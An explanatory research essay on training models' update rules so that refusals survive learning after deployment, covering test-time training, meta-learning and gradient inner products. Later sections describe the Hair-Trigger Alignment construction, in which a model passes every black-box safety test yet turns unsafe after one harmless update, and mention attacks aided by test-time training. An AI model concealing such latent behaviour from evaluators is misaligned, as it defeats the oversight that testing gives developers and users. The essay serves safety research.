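# Meta-learning update rules so that a model stays safe as it learns after deployment

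## How a model can learn after release and how that learning is trained

Some language models keep changing their own weights after release, and developers can train how they do so. This training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. One AI safety proposal would use it to keep models safe as they learn. During training, developers would simulate the later learning, check how the model behaves afterward, and adjust the model until the updated version is both safe and useful. Most of the methods it needs come from two lines of research, one on building models that learn from the text they process and the other on trying to make released models hard to retrain for harmful purposes.

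### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A language model is a very large function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. A loss is a single number that measures how poor that output is. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for that token gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

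Training lowers the loss by taking gradient steps. The gradient, written ∇ℓ(W), has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step multiplies each entry by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. For example, with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 1 is −4. A step with η = 0.1 moves w to 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a language model updates billions of weights this way at each step.

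Pre-training repeats this over an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning meant to make the model decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and still answer the rest. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback for this, a method in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the changes to the weights. All of this training happens before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. Refusals are stored in the same weights as grammar and geography, with no separate protection, so a later gradient step can in principle change them too.

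A model with fixed weights can use what it reads only while the text stays within its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and can follow the present but can't form new long-term memories. Test-time training (TTT) lets a model store some of what it reads in its weights by taking gradient steps on the text it is processing, before or while it answers.

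### The inner step and the outer loss

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest worked example. Its method, TTT-E2E, was designed to reduce computation, not to improve safety. Most language models are Transformers, stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention lets each token draw on all the tokens before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E instead writes the text into the model's weights, which keeps the computation per token constant.

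Their explanation starts from a deliberately crippled model, a Transformer without its attention layers. Such a model sees only the current token when it predicts the next one. Call the tokens x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on, and the model f with weights W. The loss at position t is

ℓ_t(W) = CE(f(x_(t−1); W), x_t),

where CE is the cross-entropy. The text supplies its own answers, so this loss needs no human labels. After each token the model takes one gradient step:

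W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1)).

Suppose the model has read x_1 and x_2 and must predict x_3. Without weight updates, it can use only x_2. With updates, it has already tried to predict x_2 from x_1 and adjusted its weights to reduce the error, so the weights hold some information about x_1 when it predicts x_3. This sequence of updates is the inner loop, and the number of updates is the horizon. The update rule is everything that determines how data changes the weights (the loss, the step size, and which weights can change).

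The inner loop has to start somewhere, and the starting weights W_0, the initialisation, come from ordinary training before release. TTT-E2E trains them for the job. During training, each sequence plays the part of a text met in use. The model runs the inner loop over it, and training then lowers the average of the losses met along the way:

L(W_0; X) = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to T.

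This is the outer loss, and the process that minimises it is the outer loop. Each term uses the weights as they stood just before the model learned from token x_t, so the model never gets credit for a token it has already trained on. The alternative is to train W_0 as if it would never change:

L_naive(W_0; X) = (1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(W_0).

Tandon and colleagues call the result TTT-naive. It updates in use by exactly the same inner step. The two outer losses differ only in the subscript on W, and that is enough to change what training can reach. Take the second token. Under the naive loss, the training signal is ∇ℓ_2(W_0), which improves the prediction from the starting weights. Under the true outer loss, the relevant weights are W_1 = W_0 − η∇ℓ_1(W_0), and the chain rule gives

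[I − η∇²ℓ_1(W_0)] ∇ℓ_2(W_1),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²ℓ_1 is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix describes how the first update would itself have been different from slightly different starting weights. Through it the outer loop can act on the learning as well as on the predictions. Computing it means taking gradients of gradients, which is expensive. A common shortcut, the first-order approximation, leaves the matrix out and treats the update as if it did not depend on W_0.

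The idea of training an initialisation this way predates language models of this size. Tandon and colleagues point to MAML, a 2017 method by Finn, Abbeel and Levine, as perhaps the closest relative in meta-learning. MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset at a time, so its outer loop needs a large collection of datasets. In TTT-E2E, a single text provides one training case, which makes it much more practical to simulate many different updates.

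The toy comparison tested how much the outer loop helps, using models two blocks deep and texts of 128 tokens, with the best learning rate found separately for each method. TTT-naive did only slightly better than the weakened model with no updates. TTT-E2E came close to a Transformer with full attention, and its loss kept falling as it read further into the text. Both methods used the same inner step, so the difference comes from the starting weights. The larger experiments do not include TTT-naive, so it is unknown how wide the gap would be in models of a practical size.

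### What changes in use and what stays frozen

Taking one gradient step per token is impractical for large models because the steps must run one after another, which is slow, and a single odd token can produce a gradient large enough to ruin the weights. TTT-E2E therefore averages the gradients over a batch of tokens and takes one step per batch. Within each batch, however, the model again cannot use the tokens it has just read, because it has not yet learned from them. Tandon and colleagues solve this with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent text. Their main model has a window of about 8,000 tokens and batches of about 1,000, so a text of about 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates.

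Most of the outer loop's training simulated only a short horizon. The main models were pre-trained on sequences of 8K tokens, or about eight inner steps, and then fine-tuned much more briefly on book text at the final sequence length of up to 128K tokens.

The inner loop updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. The embedding, normalisation and attention layers stay frozen in the inner loop, because updating them there made the outer loop unstable. The choice of a quarter came from an experiment on a model with 760 million parameters and 24 layers. With one or three layers updated, the method fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. With six it kept up, and twelve did about as well but took more compute. The updated weights in this model total 88 million parameters, so any text the model reads can change more than a tenth of it.

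Each block that updates also has a second MLP layer whose weights stay fixed during use. This static layer is meant to protect what the model learned in pre-training, because a copy may survive there if new text overwrites something in the updating layer. Tandon and colleagues kept the total number of parameters the same for a fair comparison by making all the MLPs narrower. The static layer may also be able to preserve refusals, but Tandon and colleagues did not try to store refusals in any layer, and the updating layer still contributes to every answer.

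The largest models compared had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. Their loss was measured on held-out books at context lengths up to 128K. At 128K, a Transformer with only sliding-window attention had the highest loss of all the methods, and the same architecture with TTT-E2E had the lowest. TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention held steady as the context grew, while two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, got worse relative to full attention. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K context 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

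TTT-E2E has substantial drawbacks. Compressing a text into weights discards details, so the method does badly on tests that ask for one irrelevant string hidden in a long document. On the simplest such test at 128K tokens, full attention scored 0.99 and TTT-E2E scored 0.06. Training was also 3.4 times slower than for full attention at a context of 8K tokens, where most pre-training takes place, because it requires computing gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer and adding the outer loop late, which would limit the slowdown to a small part of training, but they did not try this.

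Much of the updating model's advantage over full attention comes from the early tokens, and it appears even within the first 1K tokens, before any update has happened. Until then, the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a fixed model must be ready for every token that might follow, while an updating model only needs to be good at the present batch, because its weights will be updated before it reaches later text. If this is right, training a model to learn later also changes how it behaves before its first update, which bears on safety.

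The second is that the model learns from its own output. Once the tokens it generates have filled a batch, it takes a gradient step on them as it would on any other tokens. To test this, Tandon and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter models continue book passages for 8K tokens and scored the text with another language model, Qwen-3-8B-Base. TTT-E2E scored better than full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples, which looked reasonable. The evaluation is limited, as they acknowledge, because the long outputs that matter in practice come from models that have been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and theirs had been through neither.

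### Other ways to update weights in use

TTT-E2E needs a model built for it from the start, but related work adds updates to existing models. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update the last projection matrix of existing MLP layers. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, update the same matrix but base what the update stores on the model's own internal state one position later. After a further round of training, this change improved the scores of four open models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on a long-context test suite, including a 3.9-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B. Their procedure restores the original weights after each sample.

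Learned memory modules are a second family. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) puts a small neural network beside the attention layers and lets it learn while the model reads. Its inner loss measures how well the network recalls a stored value from a matching key. The gradient of that loss serves as a measure of surprise, so an input that the memory handles badly changes it a lot. Momentum carries some of the surprise over to the tokens that follow, and a forgetting gate erases a fraction of the old content at each step. The strength of all three effects depends on the input, and the outer loop trains that dependence along with the rest of the model. The outer loop therefore shapes part of the update rule in Titans, whereas the designers of TTT-E2E fixed the form of the step by hand. The language experiments covered models of at most 760 million parameters, and other researchers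 had trouble reproducing them. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, attributes the difficulty to the lack of released code and to several design choices that the original description left open.

Nested Learning, by Behrouz and colleagues, generalises the same idea by treating a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary Transformer is then an extreme case, because its attention adapts to every token while its MLP layers never adapt after training. Their own model, Hope, adds intermediate speeds through a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals, so that knowledge lost from a fast block may survive in a slower one. Hope also includes a module that learns its own update algorithm. IBM architect Gabe Goodhart said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not resolve forgetting,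 though he thought that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model produces a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, and is then fine-tuned on it. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning. It applies several candidate self-edits, tests each updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and reinforces the self-edits that helped. The outer loop treats the reward as a fixed score, so it doesn't compute gradients of gradients. One drawback is that each candidate takes 30 to 45 seconds to test.

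With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy on those questions was 32.7% before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Self-edits from the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, and self-edits after two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Here too, training the learning process clearly improved results with the same model and passages. However, when Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, performance on the earlier passages gradually declined. Their outer loop had rewarded success on the current passage but not retention of earlier ones.

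These methods also differ in how long a change lasts. TTT-E2E begins each new text from W_0, and the method of Ouyang and colleagues undoes its changes after every answer, while SEAL's changes are meant to stay. A reset limits the damage from a bad update to a single text or conversation, whereas persistent updates can accumulate over a horizon with no obvious end.

### Fixed weights in deployed models

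As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any widely used model changes its weights while serving the public. Accounts from earlier in the year suggest that deployed models generally do not. In April, Feng and colleagues still described "train then deploy" as the prevailing pattern. In a March paper covered by the Indian Express in *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that deployed systems stop learning and depend on teams of engineers to retrain them. Goodhart gives a commercial reason for this. Customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that learns continuously could behave differently for different users.

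Research on models that learn after deployment is moving quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, found 87 papers on weight updates during deployment and describes a blurring line between training a model and using it. Some people at the leading companies expect products to follow. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Safety methods for such models are therefore meant for systems that may arrive soon, and for now they have to be tested on research models.

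### What the outer loss leaves out

The outer loss of TTT-E2E measures only next-token prediction. Two initialisations that predict equally well across a 128K-token text therefore get the same score, even if, after 128 updates, a model that started from the first still declines a harmful request and a model that started from the second complies, so training does not favour the first. The same is true of the method of Ouyang and colleagues, whose outer loss is also next-token prediction, and of SEAL, whose reward is success on the task.

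None of these groups set out to study safety. That omission matters if the updates weaken refusals, which Tandon and colleagues could not have detected because their models had no refusal training. Some evidence of this weakening comes from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which reports that updating several open models on the user's prompt alone, with no harmful training data, raised the average success rate of attacks from 4% to 17%. The outer loop already runs the updates and evaluates the resulting model, so a developer could also test that model for safe behaviour at that point and add the result to the loss.

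## Why models that give the same answers can learn differently

A safety check in the outer loop is worth adding only if it can change something that ordinary training can't. Refusal training targets a model's present answers, but these don't determine how it will answer after an update. Two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still change very differently when trained on the same data, because the answers depend on what the weights compute together, while the gradient depends on the individual weights.

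### Two weights, one answer

The smallest example is a model with two weights, f(x) = w_2·w_1·x. Suppose we train it to output 2 for the input x = 1, using the loss ½(f − 2)² and a step size of 0.1. One copy starts with the weights (w_2, w_1) = (1, 1) and another with (10, 0.1). Both compute f(x) = x, so they give the same output for every input, and both output 1 for x = 1.

The gradient for each weight is the error, f − 2 = −1, times the other weight. In the first model, both weights therefore rise by 0.1 to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21. In the second model, w_2 rises by 0.01 to 10.01, but w_1 rises by 1 to 1.1, and the output becomes about 11.01. The same step lowers the first model's loss from 0.5 to 0.31 and raises the second model's to about 40.6.

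Reducing the step size to 0.002 would fix this particular problem, because the second model would then move about as far as the first does at 0.1. The choice of weights affects only how fast the model learns when there is a single input, but with several inputs it also affects what else changes when the model learns something.

In a larger network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two such layers in a row compute f(x) = W_2W_1x. If we replace W_1 with AW_1 and W_2 with W_2A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the A⁻¹ and the A cancel, so every output stays the same. But the gradients change. The first layer's gradient is multiplied on the left by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, and the second layer's is multiplied on the right by Aᵀ.

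The next example shows how this can affect a refusal. The input (1, 0) stands for a harmless prompt, (0, 1) stands for a harmful request, and a negative output counts as a refusal. The model is trained to output 2 instead of 1 on the harmless prompt, with the same loss and step size as before. The table gives three versions of one model, with a semicolon separating the rows of W_1.

| W_1 | W_2 | Harmless prompt, before and after | Harmful request, before and after |
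|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 → 1.31 | −1 → −1 |
| (1, 20; 0, 20) | (1, −1.05) | 1 → 1.32 | −1 → 1 |
| (1, −20; 0, 20) | (1, 0.95) | 1 → 1.30 | −1 → −3 |

All three versions compute the same function before the lesson, and they learn the lesson about equally well. The lesson is unrelated to the harmful request. Afterward, the first version refuses that request exactly as before, the second complies, and the third refuses more firmly.

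### How a lesson on one input moves another

A short formula predicts these side effects. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x, as opposed to the gradient of the loss. A gradient step on x with error e changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x). To first order, meaning for small steps, the output at another input x′ then changes by

Δf(x′) ≈ −η e ∇f(x′)·∇f(x).

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If the inner product is zero, the lesson doesn't change the model's output on x′. Otherwise, the signs of the inner product and the error determine which way the output moves. If the model already gets the lesson right, the error is zero and the lesson doesn't change any output.

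In the three versions above, the inner products between the harmless prompt and the harmful request are 0, 20 and −20, which give exactly the changes in the last column. In the two-weight model, the inner product of the input with itself is w_1² + w_2², which is 2 for the first set of weights and about 100 for the second. The formula predicts changes of 0.2 and about 10, and second-order effects account for the remaining 0.01 in each case.

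Training can therefore aim for weights where the inner products between harmless lessons and refusals are either near zero or have the sign that strengthens refusals. It also has to keep the inner products large among the things the model is supposed to learn, because a model would be useless if no lesson affected any other input.

A language model outputs a score for every possible next token, so a table of inner products replaces the single number. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses this approach to study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

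Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They measured gradient similarity at the first token of the answer, because earlier work had found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them had very similar gradients throughout training, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also trained it to refuse the harmless ones.

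They then added a training stage before the refusal lessons that pushes harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes apart in the model's internal activations. This substantially lowered the gradient similarity, and the same refusal lessons then made the model refuse harmless prompts much less often. On one set of harmless look-alikes, Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the prompts instead of 59%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 93% to 91%. The added stage also reduced general ability, with accuracy on one science question set falling from 45% to 39%.

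This is good evidence that training can shape which lessons affect which behaviour. But the opposite direction matters after release, when the lessons are mostly harmless but might weaken refusals. The inner product is the same in both directions, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states a symmetry theorem for this one-step influence. Separating the gradients should therefore also protect refusals from harmless lessons, at least to first order, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

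The formula covers one update, but a model that learns after deployment may go through hundreds. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the gradient similarity between two inputs as relatively stable throughout training, and Lu and colleagues saw the same during refusal training. If this also holds for learning after deployment, a separation that the outer loop creates could last beyond the first few updates.

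### The same effect in real networks

Transformers contain many pairs of matrices that behave like the two weights. Attention compares tokens through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so a developer can multiply one matrix by a number c and divide the other by c without changing any prediction. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that no standard optimiser keeps two such versions equivalent as they train with the same learning rate.

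This includes Adam, the most common family of optimisers for language models. Adam adjusts each step for the recent size of the gradients, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In one of Kim's examples, the output is the product of two weights and the target is 0. Weights of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1. After one Adam step with a step size of 0.1, the output is 0.81 if the weights started at (1, 1) and 0 if they started at (10, 0.1).

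Kim also tested the effect on a language model of 124 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps he made a copy, rescaled its matrix pairs, and trained the original and the copy for another 5,000 steps. At the restart their losses differed by less than 0.0001. By the end, the original had an average perplexity of 20.8 over seven runs and the copy 24.6 (perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better). Rebalancing the pairs at the restart and at regular intervals afterward removed almost all of this difference.

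Kim's copies differ by a deliberate edit. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a model's training history can have a similar effect. They trained one model on English and Korean and a second, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

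Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly. The model that had started from random weights learned much more slowly, at close to the oracle's pace. The same pattern appeared when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division. The imitations were not exact, so small differences in output might explain some of the gap. But the starting weights are the more likely explanation, because the model that had started from random weights was also an inexact copy and did not learn quickly.

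This result is discouraging for any method that trains only on outputs. Training had made the bilingual model behave like one that never learned Korean, but most of what it needed to use Korean again was evidently still in its weights.

### What no black-box test can certify

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about safety testing. They begin with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where y is an output the model must not give to input x. For example, x could be a question about how to build a bomb, and y any answer with usable instructions. A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O.

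Their second definition concerns post-update safety, meaning safe behaviour after the weights have changed. Let V be a set of update data. One gradient step with step size α turns the weights θ into

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V).

The model is post-update aligned with respect to V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every α ≥ 0. The case α = 0 is static alignment, so post-update alignment implies static alignment. The definition is weak in that it covers only one step, but strong in that it includes step sizes large enough to wreck the model. The theorem doesn't rely on such large steps, because its construction works at any single step size chosen in advance.

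The theorem shows that static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and that no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries. Under mild conditions, both results hold for any non-empty O and V, whether or not the update data is harmless.

The proof uses the matrix A from the example above. Bakman and colleagues start with a network that is aligned both before and after the update. They write its final layer as two linear layers, W_2W_1, and replace them by W_2A⁻¹ and AW_1. Let x̄ be the sum of the inputs in V, each multiplied by the model's error on it. After one step, the output at a forbidden input x_0 is exactly

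f⁺(x_0) = f(x_0) − η(x̄·x_0)‖W_2A⁻¹‖² − η(AW_1x̄)·(AW_1x_0) + η²f(x̄)(x̄·x_0).

Only the two middle terms contain A. Stretching or squeezing the hidden layer along one well-chosen direction moves the updated model's output at x_0 continuously, as far up or down as desired, so some A makes that output exactly the forbidden value. Before the update, the altered model and the original give the same answer to every query, so a black-box test must return the same result for both, and that result is wrong for one of them.

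The formal proof is narrower than the general statement. It covers only models that output a single number, use squared-error loss, and learn only in their last two layers. It also excludes some special cases, such as an update set on which the model makes no errors. Bakman and colleagues argue that the construction extends to other losses. The restriction to two layers limits the result less than it might seem, because freezing the other layers only makes the altered model harder to build.

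In a second theorem, Bakman and colleagues measure how much behaviour can be hidden in a model by counting the forbidden pairs that the model produces after the update. If the hidden layer has width h, a suitable A can make one update produce any m chosen forbidden outputs, provided that h > m + 1 and some further conditions hold. Each forbidden output adds one equation that A must satisfy, and the hidden layer provides h + 1 unknowns. The amount of behaviour that can be hidden therefore grows linearly with width, as long as the layer's input grows with it, so a large model can contain a great deal of behaviour that no query can reveal.

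Bakman and colleagues also built language models that pass standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy but fail them after a single update on harmless data.

### Whether ordinary training produces such models

The theorem shows that fragile models exist, but not that developers are likely to produce one by accident. The matrix A in the proof depends on the update data, the step size and the forbidden output, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a matrix that matches all three. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their accompanying post, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, describes extreme fragility as unlikely to arise in benign training but treats the question as open.

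*Neural Mechanics* (2020) explains that with ReLU or linear layers, the gradients of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights constrain each other. In the two-weight model, this keeps the difference between the squares of the weights constant during training, in the limit of very small gradient steps. The difference is 0 for the weights (1, 1) and 99.99 for (10, 0.1), so such training can't turn the first model into the second.

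Real training takes larger steps and uses other optimisers, so this balance can drift. Kim found that the query and key matrices of Pythia 410M, a public language model, had come to differ in size by a factor of up to about 6 in the deeper layers. In the two-weight model, a ratio of 6 would mean weights of about 2.45 and 0.41, and the first step would move the output to 1.63 instead of 1.21. Learning would be noticeably faster, but the change would be far smaller than with a ratio of 100, which moves the output to 11.01. Kim's ratio measures only scale, and no one appears to have measured how far ordinary training drifts toward the kind of mixing in the second row of the table.

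Milder problems are more plausible. Bakman and colleagues suggest that a model might naturally lose its alignment after many harmless updates or a few hostile ones. This gradual loss seems to be the main concern for a developer's own model. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger also has to consider that its maker may have made it fragile on purpose.

The language models that Bakman and colleagues built are not exact copies of safe ones, so a thorough enough set of questions might expose them before any update. The theorem avoids this objection. For the language models, Bakman and colleagues reply that a model's maker could arrange for it to pass any fixed benchmark. This seems right for public benchmarks but is less convincing for tests that the evaluator keeps secret.

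### Consequences for training and testing

Because models that give the same answers can learn differently, unsafe learning can go unnoticed, but a developer can also choose safe learning. Refusal training gives all three versions in the table the same score, whereas an outer loop that scores the model after a simulated update can move toward the safer versions without having to change its current answers.

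Some researchers already use this freedom to improve training, though not to make it safer. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes work that moves weights between settings with equal loss in order to change the gradient. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) rescales the neurons of ReLU networks, which leaves their function unchanged, to try to steer later training onto a better path. Neither involves refusals, but both treat a model's response to future gradients as something a developer can adjust separately from its outputs.

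Safety stored this way could be easy to disturb. Kim's rebalancing converts every rescaled version of a matrix pair to the same balanced setting. That would remove fragility that came only from scale, but presumably also any protection that an outer loop had stored in the scale. More complicated mixing, like that in the table, can survive rebalancing.

A developer can't confirm the outer loop's effect by asking the model questions before release, because a model in any row of the table could get a perfect refusal score. In a short summary of their paper, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. With access to the weights, a developer can estimate the gradient inner products between harmless lessons and harmful requests, but this takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues had to approximate them because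 the full calculation is infeasible for a model of 7 billion parameters. Running updates and testing the result is more direct, but it gives much less evidence about updates that weren't tried. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a fixed copy of the model can't use either method.

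## Putting a safety term in the outer loop

If its loss includes safety measured after the simulated update, an outer loop can favour the safer of two models that give the same answers.

### The objective

Let θ be the starting weights, u a piece of update data (such as a document that a user uploads), and ℓ_u the inner loss on that data. One inner step gives

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ_u(θ).

The safety loss L_safe is a number that falls as the model behaves more safely on a chosen set of prompts. It could be the cross-entropy of refusals to a list of harmful requests. The outer loop then minimises

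J(θ) = E_u[L_task(θ′) + λL_safe(θ′)] + μL_safe(θ),

where E_u is the average over simulated updates and the positive numbers λ and μ set how much safety counts against task performance. With a longer horizon, θ′ stands for the weights after all the inner steps.

*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) used an objective of this kind to train image classifiers and simple control agents to work in conditions missing from their training data, such as pictures from a new type of camera. Each training step randomly splits the data sources into two groups, takes a trial gradient step on one group, and adds the updated model's loss on the other to the objective. If harmful requests replace the second group, the added term becomes a loss on the model's safety after the update.

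Each of the three terms in J rules out a trivial solution that the other two allow. Without the task term, the outer loop could succeed by producing a model that learns nothing, because a model that starts safe stays safe if ∇ℓ_u is zero for every u. The outer loop could even destroy the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with noise would make a safeguard very hard to remove but leave the model useless. The task loss also has to cover the right tasks. If it measures only next-token prediction on documents, it doesn't penalize a model for refusing every request in a chat.

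Without the λ term, J is refusal training plus an outer loop like that of TTT-E2E. This would train the model to refuse and to learn well, but no term would measure whether it still refuses after learning.

Without the μ term, the outer loop doesn't require the model to be safe until it has taken a step, but users always use the starting weights first. In TTT-E2E, those weights produce roughly the first thousand tokens of every text. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives an example of a skill that appears only after the update. The tasks are sine waves with random amplitude and phase, and the model must learn each wave from ten sampled points. Before learning, the meta-trained model outputs approximately zero everywhere, which is the average of all the waves but useless for predicting any one of them. After 32 gradient steps, it fits the new wave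 closely. An outer loop that scored only post-update safety could similarly produce a model whose refusals appear only after the first update.

### What one step does to the safety loss

The earlier formula for how a lesson on one input changes the output on another also works for the safety loss. The inner step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ_u(θ), so to first order, with angle brackets for the inner product,

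L_safe(θ − η∇ℓ_u) ≈ L_safe(θ) − η⟨∇L_safe, ∇ℓ_u⟩.

Learning the task lowers the safety loss when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative. Training on the λ term therefore favours weights at which learning the task does not raise the safety loss.

Of the three versions of the small model in the earlier table, the third would score best on the λ term, because the harmless lesson makes that version refuse more firmly.

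That preference can go too far because the expansion rewards an ever larger inner product. The outer loop may find weights at which every update strengthens refusals, including refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. Li and colleagues derive the same expansion for their own objective and propose a variant that divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, so that it rewards only a shared direction. This would stop the outer loop from improving its objective by enlarging the gradients, but refusals could still spread, so the task loss also needs to include harmless prompts that look harmful.

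The expansion also has a blind spot. Refusal training brings a model close to a minimum of the safety loss, where ∇L_safe is nearly zero. The inner product is then small for every lesson, whether or not the lesson is dangerous. What matters there is the next term in the series,

½η²(∇ℓ_u)ᵀ∇²L_safe(∇ℓ_u),

which measures how steeply the safety loss curves upward in the direction of the update. It grows with the square of the distance moved, so it can be negligible after one step and large after fifty in the same direction. For this reason an outer loop should run the update and measure the result instead of relying on the inner product at the start.

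### The exact gradient and the shortcut from MAML

To minimise J, the outer loop needs to know how the safety loss after the update depends on the weights before it. The gradient has the same form as in TTT-E2E, with the safety loss in place of the later prediction loss:

∇_θ L_safe(θ′) = [I − η∇²ℓ_u(θ)]∇L_safe(θ′).

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows how the update would have changed from a different starting point. Each of the k inner steps has its own bracketed term containing a Hessian, and the outer loop multiplies these terms together.

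This calculation comes from MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. They designed it for few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a handful of examples. Each round of MAML samples a batch of tasks, takes an inner step on a few examples of each, measures the loss of the updated weights on fresh examples of the same task, and adjusts the initial weights, which are all that MAML trains, to reduce the total loss.

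Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that replaces the whole bracket with I. The outer gradient is then simply

∇L_safe(θ′),

or, in their case, the gradient of the task loss at θ′. This is the first-order approximation, and Tamirisa and colleagues use a form of it to train models against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It still differs from ordinary refusal training, because it runs the update and takes the gradient at the updated weights. But it drops the term that records how the starting weights change the update itself.

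The remaining training signal moves the model toward parameters from which a given update leaves it safe, but it does not directly train the model to make a different update.

### A model with three numbers

A model whose prediction is a + c·b illustrates the difference. The task is to predict 1, with the loss ½(error)² and a step size of 0.1. The inner loop starts from a = 0 and b = 1 and updates both. The outer loop sets c, which stays fixed after deployment. The model counts as safe if b is at least 0.8.

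The gradient of the task loss is the error with respect to a, and c times the error with respect to b. So c determines how much each lesson moves b, the weight that safety depends on. The table compares two values of c.

| Inner steps taken | b with c = −0.5 | Error with c = −0.5 | b with c = 0 | Error with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.50 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.925 | −1.31 | 1 | −0.90 |
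| 2 | 0.859 | −1.15 | 1 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.802 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0.752 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.66 |

With c = −0.5, an outer loop that simulates three steps sees no violation, and the fourth step breaks the safety requirement. If the lesson continues, b approaches 0.4. With c = 0, b never moves, however long the lesson lasts. (For this single target c = 1 would do even better, because the model would start out correct and have nothing to learn. A real outer loop has to prepare for many different lessons and can't start out right on all of them.)

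Now suppose that the outer loop can adjust the starting value of b as well as c, and that its safety loss depends only on b and falls as b rises. After one step, the updated value is

b′ = b − 0.1·c·(a + cb − 1).

At c = −0.5, the derivative of b′ with respect to c is 0.2, so the exact gradient pushes c up toward 0 and changes how the model learns. The first-order gradient for c is the derivative of the safety loss with respect to c at the updated weights. This is zero because the safety loss doesn't contain c, so the safety term contributes nothing to the outer loop's update of c.

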